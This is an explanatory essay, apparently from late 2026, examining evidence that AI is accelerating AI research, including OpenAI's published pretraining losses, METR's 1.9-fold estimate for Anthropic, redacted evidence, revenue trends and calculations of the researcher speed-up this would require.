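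In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of that time. According to Anthropic's summary of the METR trend, the time horizon rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours a year after that. The first jump was about 22-fold and the second eightfold, but most of the first was in the range where longer tasks are barely harder. On Fithian's scale, progress was probably faster in the second year, so the chart of time horizons may hide some acceleration.

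### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The clearest sign of a speed-up came after Christiano's lectures. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* showing how well OpenAI's models predict text at the end of pretraining, the long first phase of training in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. AI companies normally keep such figures secret. Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that later methods mainly harness it. He published the figures hoping that companies would adopt the measure for shared safety standards.

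Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or 0.69. At 10%, the loss would be 2.30. The pretraining loss is the average over all the tokens in a text, and lower is better.

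OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the values. The last column below converts each loss into the probability the model typically gave the correct token (the geometric mean).

| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
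| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

METR analysed the figures two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the loss of 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines, with the best fit placing the break between them in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. At the later rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to the range in the last row in about five or six months.

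Ordinary scaling laws predict the opposite. Each doubling of compute reduces the loss by slightly less than the last, so the curve should flatten if compute grows steadily. Either something changed in 2026 or the measurement is wrong.

The factor of seven exaggerates the change, however, because it compares 2026 with an unusually slow period. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released at most 15 months apart. That is at least 0.06 a year, so the pace in 2026 is at most about two and a half times as fast. The loss then plateaued, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but through later stages of training and step-by-step reasoning, which this measure doesn't capture. Part of the speedup in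 2026 came from OpenAI making progress in pretraining again.

The plateau may also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, which would make the later models look worse than they are. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the whole shape of the curve could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but says it's possible. OpenAI also admits it had little held-out text to measure with.

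OpenAI didn't say how much compute each model took, and Raschka would have liked to see the losses plotted against it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether lower losses came from better methods or bigger training runs. Size clearly matters, since GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. The mix of training data matters too, because a model that trains on more code will predict code better without necessarily improving at anything else.

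The figures give even less information about AI's own contribution. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3, which OpenAI released in February 2026. According to Wiblin, coding agents became good enough for substantial projects only around December 2025, when OpenAI had probably already done most of GPT-5.3's pretraining. People were therefore probably responsible for most of the initial acceleration, though AI could have contributed much more to later models.

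The loss record is a useful test of Christiano's argument because he didn't rely on it in public, though he may have known the figures already, since he attends OpenAI's board meetings. The curve turned sharply downward in the year he said progress sped up, which would not have happened if progress had been steady or slowing. So the record supports the first step of his argument, at least for OpenAI, but doesn't settle whether the comparison with mathematics holds. Pachocki writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

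### Messy and open-ended work

METR's November tests also included tasks with no answer key. Models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

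Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so a result of zero is a serious problem for the view that models can already replace researchers. That result doesn't conflict with Anthropic's finding that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026. In Anthropic's main example, tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing and an engineer asked Claude to find out why. Claude had to work out how to do this itself, but anyone could see whether the crashes stopped. Success is harder to check when designing an evaluation, because an evaluation can run perfectly and still measure nothing of interest.

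Models also look worse when people judge their work by more than an automatic test. In March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench fixes that passed the tests, according to METR's *Notes*. That result concerns older models, but *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) has more recent evidence, from data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. It compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in this real work with the length that benchmark scores imply. The benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

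Some of this gap may come from differences in how well the people being timed knew the code. METR's experts see each codebase for the first time, and Wiblin thinks someone who knows it well might need only a tenth of the time in some cases. If OpenAI based its task times on experienced staff, that could explain a factor of up to ten, leaving a factor of about three. Even the full factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current rate. The bigger problem for Christiano's forecast is Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. If that is right, performance on real work is falling further behind benchmark performance instead of following it with a fixed delay.

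Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, also found uneven progress. Around the time reasoning models arrived, progress sped up in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but not on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. Models get only five attempts at each problem on that benchmark and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies had not trained them for such conditions. If so, the result is a reason for caution about the comparison with mathematics, because frontier research also allows few attempts when each one is a large training run.

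Anthropic expects that research judgement may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. So far its main evidence is the rise from 51% to 64% on those 129 moments. METR's zero comes from a single round of testing, so it can't rule out rapid improvement. A second round with newer models would be much more informative.

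## What does the 1.9-fold figure measure?

The 1.9 figure is the ratio of two rates of progress. METR estimated how many points a year Anthropic's models had gained since October 2025 on a scale that combines benchmark scores, then divided that by their yearly gain between March 2024 and October 2025. If the estimate is right, the models improved about as much in a year after October 2025 as they would have in almost two years at the earlier rate.

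Christiano cited METR's finding as outside evidence that AI already speeds up its own development. Public benchmark scores suggest that progress sped up, but METR's belief that AI caused most of the speed-up rests largely on evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish.

### How METR studied the company

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed employees about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

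METR had more access than outsiders usually get. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a model that did not yet exist. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not try out the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. METR therefore depended on the scores Anthropic had recorded.

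For unreleased models, METR could use the day most Anthropic employees got access. Launch dates are a poor guide to the pace of research, because a company that starts holding its models back longer will seem to slow down even if its research hasn't.

### From many benchmarks to one number

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because models fail nearly all of it when it is new and pass nearly all of it a year or two later. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one long scale, and Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, does the same with the company's own results.

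The method gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half of it right. The general formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Nobody knows these values in advance. A computer searches for the set of capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduces all the recorded scores at once.

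Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and s is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability of 140 should then score 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 150 should score 88% and 50%. The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate capability from scores. An old model tested only on easy benchmarks can therefore be compared with a new one tested only on hard benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link the two.

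The scale becomes unreliable where models pass almost everything. On the easy benchmark, models at 170 and 180 would score 98% and 99%, so a few badly written questions could hide a real ten-point gain or produce a false one. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues, also at METR, gave the same warning about public models, whose research abilities they found increasingly hard to measure.

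### A ratio of slopes

If a company's models improve steadily, their scores plotted against time lie near a straight line, and its slope is the pace of progress. METR fitted one slope to the period before October 2025 and another to the period after it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) gives the newer slope as about 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an older slope of about 15.

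If a model had scored 150 in October 2025, Anthropic's best model a year later would have scored 165 at the older pace and 179 at the newer pace. The 1.9 figure is the 29-point gain at the newer pace divided by the 15-point gain at the older pace.

The 1.9-fold figure is a ratio of two slopes, so it doesn't mean that the newer model is 1.9 times as capable. A score of 179 is 19% higher than 150, but even that percentage is meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. If Epoch had set every score 100 points lower, the same two models would score 50 and 79, a difference of 58%, and the ratio of the slopes would still be 1.9. Similarly, a room can warm up twice as fast as it did yesterday, even though it makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C.

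The figure also doesn't measure how fast people at Anthropic work. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, which readers could easily misread as saying that each employee works twice as fast. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered with emoji and without much thought. Some gap between the two figures is normal in any case, because experiments still take time to run.

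### How uncertain is the estimate?

METR published several versions of the ratio. The last column below converts each one into months of earlier progress per year.

| Estimate | Ratio | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5–2.8 | 18–34 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 | 13–35 |
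| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 24 |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 or 3 | 16 or 36 |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed within a benchmark. That assumption determines the shape of the curve that turns scores into capabilities, and it matters most near the top, where the newest models are. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. So the public benchmark scores are compatible with both almost no acceleration and a near tripling, although values around 2 are more natural.

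The ratio of 1.4 for all developers is harder to interpret, and Bot Mutiny gives METR's two interpretations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores less reliable than Anthropic's. Christiano's forecast is about the whole field, so the lower number deserves more attention than it has had, although only one company would need to reach superintelligence.

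METR's time horizons, which are based on how long tasks take a person, offer a rough cross-check. As dprkay notes, steady gains on an index like this go together with time horizons that double at regular intervals. A slope twice as steep should therefore halve the doubling time. METR's published doubling time has fallen only from about four months to 3.6, a speed-up of about 1.1. That trend covers public models from many developers and has serious measurement problems of its own, including the uneven difficulty scale that Fithian found, but it agrees better with the 1.4 than with the 1.9.

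Anthropic may also have trained its models for the benchmarks. A constant amount of this training would raise the scores in both periods and leave the ratio about the same, so it would have to have increased after October 2025 to inflate the figure much. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) lists this among METR's reasons why its estimate could be too high, along with the possibility that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow.

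Most of METR's team reached the overall judgement of "about twice" by weighing the 1.9-fold benchmark result together with non-public evidence, though some disagreed. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, because those are the tasks in the benchmarks.

### A faster pace or a single jump?

A single jump can produce the same total as a change of slope. In the example above, a company whose best model suddenly gained 14 points and otherwise kept to the old pace of 15 a year would also reach 179 after twelve months. The two cases lead to very different forecasts, because progress returns to the old pace after a jump but stays faster after a change of slope.

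The scores of unreleased models kept climbing after Mythos, a class of models above Anthropic's Opus models. This counts against a single jump at Mythos, the obvious place for one, though Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a step up there and no other change. Including the most recent of the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had given in an earlier model's documentation, to 1.9.

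dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph with different lines and found that a compromise between the two, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well. But researchers need time to learn to use a new model, and more time to train other models with its help. If the slope changes ten weeks after Mythos instead, the ratio of the new slope to the old is 1.69. dprkay's best guess is that the ratio was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2. If so, METR's average is about right for the present but doesn't show that the pace is still increasing, which would support Christiano's argument better than a constant doubling. dprkay concedes that the whole pattern could be noise, because there are few models, each with a wide margin of error, and one can fit several explanations to the data by choosing where the line bends.

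In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running LessWrong thread, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) accepts that Anthropic's slope changed but doubts that AI assistance changed it. On Epoch's public index, the field as a whole had already sped up about twofold in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching correct answers after working through a problem step by step. The 2024 speed-up came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show a very similar change, but not until late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because they weren't good enough then. So perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later. If AI assistance had come on top of that benefit, one would expect the leading edge of the field to be moving at four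 times its original pace, but it has not sped up a second time.

This explanation would account for the lower ratio of 1.4, because the earlier slope already includes the 2024 speed-up when OpenAI's models are in the comparison. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so for the explanation to hold, its large-scale training of this kind must have taken effect well after that.

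METR believes that AI is the main reason the pace is still high a year later. The steeper slope alone isn't enough evidence for this, because OpenAI's slope also stayed steep after 2024 without much help from AI.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic now works at twice its old pace, it would work at about 1.2 times that pace without AI, which adds the other 0.8. If it really works at only 1.3 times its old pace, AI adds about a quarter of that pace. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, says it has no decisive evidence on AI's role, and found no agreement among Anthropic's staff.

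It is more confident in ruling out training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute grew throughout both periods, so it contributed to both the older slope and the newer one. To make the slope steeper, compute would have had to start growing faster than before. METR had the company's internal figures and concluded that faster compute growth was not the explanation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this conclusion. dprkay wonders whether it rules out a one-off jump from an unusually large model, or only a lasting change in the growth of compute.

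AI may have helped by letting researchers test more ideas. One researcher said in an interview that coding up a single idea could take a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone. With AI writing the code, they try far more ideas. Better coding agents could plausibly lead to better models this way, even if the AI has no ideas of its own. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". So far the acceleration comes from people working with AI rather than from the closed loop in step 5 of Christiano's argument.

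Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring as a reason for the faster pace. One called it the biggest factor, and the other put it among the two biggest. But Anthropic was also hiring before October 2025, so, as with compute, staff growth explains a faster pace only if hiring sped up or the new people were unusually good.

Tadepalli objects that METR's argument about training compute leaves out experiment compute. Once AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips to test them on, and those chips then cause part of the speed-up. Counting them, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. The model behind this is that

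software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the effect on a log scale. As a rough check, 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion.

How far this lowers AI's share depends on how much experiment compute Anthropic added and on what counts as a cause. If the company bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI is indirectly responsible for the chips' contribution too. For Christiano's forecast, this accounting matters less than the fact that a company can copy an AI researcher in seconds but has to buy, power and house every additional chip. The more of the past year's speed-up came from chips, the less we can infer from it about what better AI could achieve with a company's existing chips.

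### The redacted evidence

Anthropic could redact any information that was not public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause are also missing. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version.

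Anthropic explained that the redacted details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI is speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. In its favour, it kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, and it doesn't seem to have gone looking for this result. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside METR, had expected a ratio of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. However, METR admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic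 and declined an offer, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Mowshowitz thinks METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. It is plausible that the hidden evidence strengthens the case for the acceleration itself, but less safe to assume that it all points to AI as the cause. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. dprkay pointed to a remark by one Anthropic researcher whose "favored interpretation" was a factor other than AI. Anthropic had redacted what that factor was. A company would want to keep a new training method secret if rivals could copy it, and such a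 method could speed up progress whether or not AI had helped to find it.

### Slowing revenue growth

Patel challenged Christiano on the podcast, asking why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if METR was right that the pace of AI progress had doubled. Companies might expect faster progress to make their revenue grow faster too.

Anthropic's revenue had been growing very quickly until then. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026) reports that the company's stock market filing gives revenue of about $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. About $11.6 billion of that came in the second quarter, leaving $4.7 billion for the first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that growth slowed in the third quarter and thinks it probably picked up again in the fourth.

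Anthropic's revenue multiplied by 2.4 in one quarter in the spring, a rate that would multiply it by about 36 in a year. No company could keep that up for long from a base of billions of dollars, however capable its models were. Growth of only 50% in the third quarter would have been a sharp slowdown, but still a fivefold annual rate.

The boom before the slowdown is no better evidence for METR's estimate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026. The total sped up mainly because Anthropic became a larger part of it. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year all along, and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

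Revenue is a loose measure of technical progress for other reasons too. METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released, which bring in no money from customers. Businesses take time to change how they work, and competition can push prices down while the models get better. The objection is stronger when it is about the kind of progress METR measured, because customers pay for help with messy work as well as for answers that a computer can score. If AECI scores keep rising at the new pace for another year and customers' spending does not respond, that would suggest the gains are narrower than the index implies, though a single slow quarter would be too little evidence.

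### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 is met if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

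In May, before the assessment, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which had put the risk of a catastrophe from automated research very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that included too few people and asked vague questions, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR recommended that the company report other measurements that would give earlier warning.

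Anthropic addressed acceleration directly in its next risk report, in August. In the public version, it called the speed-up from AI significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less definite in a private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below 2 and, in its view, more likely too high than too low, but it said a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR published its verdict on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning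 threshold.

Anthropic's public position changed within days. In early November, it wrote in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that it already had. On 9 November, in the documentation for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, the day of Christiano's lecture on self-improving AI, Anthropic stated in a further amendment that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the reasoning for this, which rests on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about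 where the company's research is going.

The filing is a forecast by the people who can see the redacted evidence, so it should not count as a second measurement of the doubling. Anthropic also has reasons to sound confident. Mowshowitz describes recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan in its stock market filing, and the investors it is courting may welcome news that the plan is working. However, the policy sets a stricter test than METR's estimate. It compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered, while METR compares it with a particular nineteen months that may have been slow for Anthropic. A company could therefore truthfully report that it had doubled its recent pace without having observed the doubling that its policy describes.

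## How much faster must researchers work for AI progress to double?

Ajeya Cotra estimates that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast to keep the company's progress at twice its old pace. Cotra published the calculation on 6 November 2026, the day after METR released its assessment. The speedup has to be this large because progress also depends on chips for training models and testing ideas.

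The calculation provides a way to check METR's finding. If AI is the main reason the pace has nearly doubled, researchers should be getting several times as much done as they would without it, and other evidence should show this.

### From overall progress to better methods

Researchers measure an improvement in training methods by its compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to get the same result. A method that needs only a third of the compute has a multiplier of 3. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers found so far, and Cotra uses it to measure overall progress.

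Suppose a company's training compute triples every year and better methods add the equivalent of another tripling. Its effective compute then grows ninefold a year. At twice that pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) a year. If training compute still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three triplings a year instead of one. Methods therefore have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast.

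The general formula is

required speed-up of software progress = 1 + (a − 1)/s

where a is the overall acceleration factor and s is the share of the earlier growth that came from software. In the example, a is 2 and s is 0.5. Cotra thinks a doubling would require software progress to go about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which corresponds to a value of s between two thirds and a half. With METR's estimate of 1.9 and s at 0.5, the answer is 2.8.

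The formula assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, which fits METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the AECI, the benchmark scale METR used. If points have become easier to gain, for instance because Anthropic now trains its models more for the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks, Anthropic's methods may have improved more slowly than the formula implies.

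### From better methods to faster researchers

Cotra uses a simple economic formula, called Cobb-Douglas, for how researchers and chips combine to produce better methods. It multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power that reflects its importance. If labour and experiment compute matter equally,

software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

Doubling both labour and chips doubles software progress. Doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.41, the square root of 2, because the researchers have no more chips to run their tests on. Labour has to quadruple to double software progress without extra chips. The labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it, so it equals the square of the speed-up in software progress. METR's estimated speed-up of 2.8 gives a labour uplift of 2.8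 squared, or about 8.

Changing the exact powers has a modest effect. Ryan Greenblatt suggests 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, which lowers the required speedup from about 8 times to about 6.5 times.

Cotra compares an uplift of 8 to a time warp in which researchers think, read, talk and type many times faster than the world outside. Eight times as many people would get less done, since they would duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved an uplift of 8 by hiring any number of people.

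METR guessed that AI causes only about 80% of the acceleration, which lowers how much faster researchers must work. On that assumption, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, that AI alone speeds up progress about 1.7-fold. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. By Cotra's method, speeding up progress 1.7-fold requires a labour uplift of about 6.

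The table applies the same method to several of METR's estimates, with s set to 0.5 and no extra compute for experiments. Every row except the second attributes the whole acceleration to AI.

| Estimate | Overall acceleration | Software progress | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Main analysis, 80% due to AI | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3 |
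| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

Squaring magnifies the uncertainty in METR's estimate. The highest acceleration in the table is less than three times the lowest, but the labour uplifts differ by a factor of 16. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 at this stage, which allows for some doubt about METR's figure and AI's share but excludes the results of the lowest and highest analyses. The required uplift also depends on the share s. If software had supplied two thirds of the earlier growth instead of half, the first row would require an uplift of 5.5.

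### Why Cotra raises the estimate to ten

Researchers tend to find the easier improvements first, so each new compute multiplier takes more work than the last. Before AI helped much, Anthropic kept up its pace by hiring more people and buying more chips. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, but the human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months at that pace, the necessary uplift may be about 10.

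How far to raise the estimate is largely a guess. If the extra progress so far means that the next improvement takes 12% more research effort (labour and chips combined) than it otherwise would, the requirement rises from 8 to about 10. If it takes 50% more, the requirement rises to nearly 18. Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

The same reasoning makes a lasting acceleration harder to explain than a brief one. If a company's AI tools made its staff eight times as fast and then stopped improving, the company's progress would gradually slow down again.

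### What Anthropic's staff say

Cotra notes that the result is surprisingly close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about 12 in October. Working backward from 12, the formulas give software progress 3.5 times as fast and overall progress 2.2 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Neither number is reliable enough to make the match impressive. The calculation can give almost anything from 1.4 to more than 20, and the October figure comes from the Slack polls that people answered with emoji.

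Anthropic ran a more careful poll in March 2026. It asked 130 people across its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many people may not have thought carefully about their answers. If both polls were accurate, the uplift tripled in seven months.

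Before that, the company had relied on surveys of fewer than 20 people, such as the one METR criticised in May. The March poll surveyed enough people, but a larger sample doesn't help if most of them misjudge their own speed in the same direction.

METR had found that developers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a trial in early 2025, it randomly decided which tasks 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The trial used much weaker models, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives evidence that newer ones do speed developers up.

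METR could not say by how much, because its trial method had stopped working. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to save them so much time. Others ran several AI agents at once, so the time they spent on each task was no longer a useful measure. The later results therefore probably understate the benefit. The slowdown measured in 2025 doesn't show how AI affects researchers' speed now, but it is still a good reason not to take their own estimates at face value.

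People can also be right about their speed and still overstate how much they have gained. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April. The median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. AI lets people quickly make things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard for their data, and many of these are not worth much.

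In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is roughly a fiftyfold speed-up if Claude made all the fixes within that month. But nobody would have done the work without AI, and it was not research into better models.

Seven respondents estimated a gain of tenfold or more in the value of their work on at least two questions. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know the 2025 trial well, reported smaller gains than any other group.

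If Anthropic's staff overstate their gains in the same proportion as METR's respondents did when they answered about speed, the reported figure of 12 falls to between 5.6 and 8, and the March figure of 4 falls to between 1.9 and 2.7. This correction is crude because the answers about value were also self-reports. An uplift of 5.6 to 8 would still be enough to account for most of METR's acceleration.

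### What the growth in code shows

Anthropic also has a measure that doesn't depend on opinion: the amount of code its engineers merge into the company's codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much per person per day as in 2024. Output per person was flat from 2021 through 2024, so using any of those years as the baseline gives about the same result. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic says the eightfold increase "almost certainly" overstates the true productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and doesn't measure their quality.

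Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the figure implies for a researcher's whole job. Besides coding, researchers read, plan, discuss and interpret results, and Kwa assumes that coding took up about half their time before AI. If AI helps only with coding, and coding and other work combine in the same way as labour and chips in Cotra's formula, the labour uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

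The answer barely changes if coding and other work combine differently. Suppose other work holds researchers back so much that they now spend only 17% of their time on code. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they must code 23 times as fast, and they also have many more hours for other work. Kwa's model gives an uplift of 2.75. At the other extreme, coding can largely replace other work, and researchers spend 95% of their time on it. They need to code only 4.2 times as fast, and the uplift is about 3.1.

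Kwa also considers a strict bottleneck, where extra code is useless without a matching amount of other work. Even infinitely fast coding would then only double the amount of code, because researchers who spent all their time on the other half of the job could do at most twice as much of it. An eightfold increase in code rules out such a bottleneck, provided that researchers write only code worth their time.

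That condition may not hold. AI probably helps most with code where mistakes don't matter much, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate was very imprecise. Dividing the eightfold increase by that factor lowers the uplift to about 2.

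Kwa's colleagues at METR also produce a lot of code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as code that redoes a project's entire statistical analysis as a single sanity check. If half of the remaining code at Anthropic contributed nothing to research, the square-root formula would give an uplift of only 1.5. Some of Anthropic's code also goes into products, which can earn money without improving the next model.

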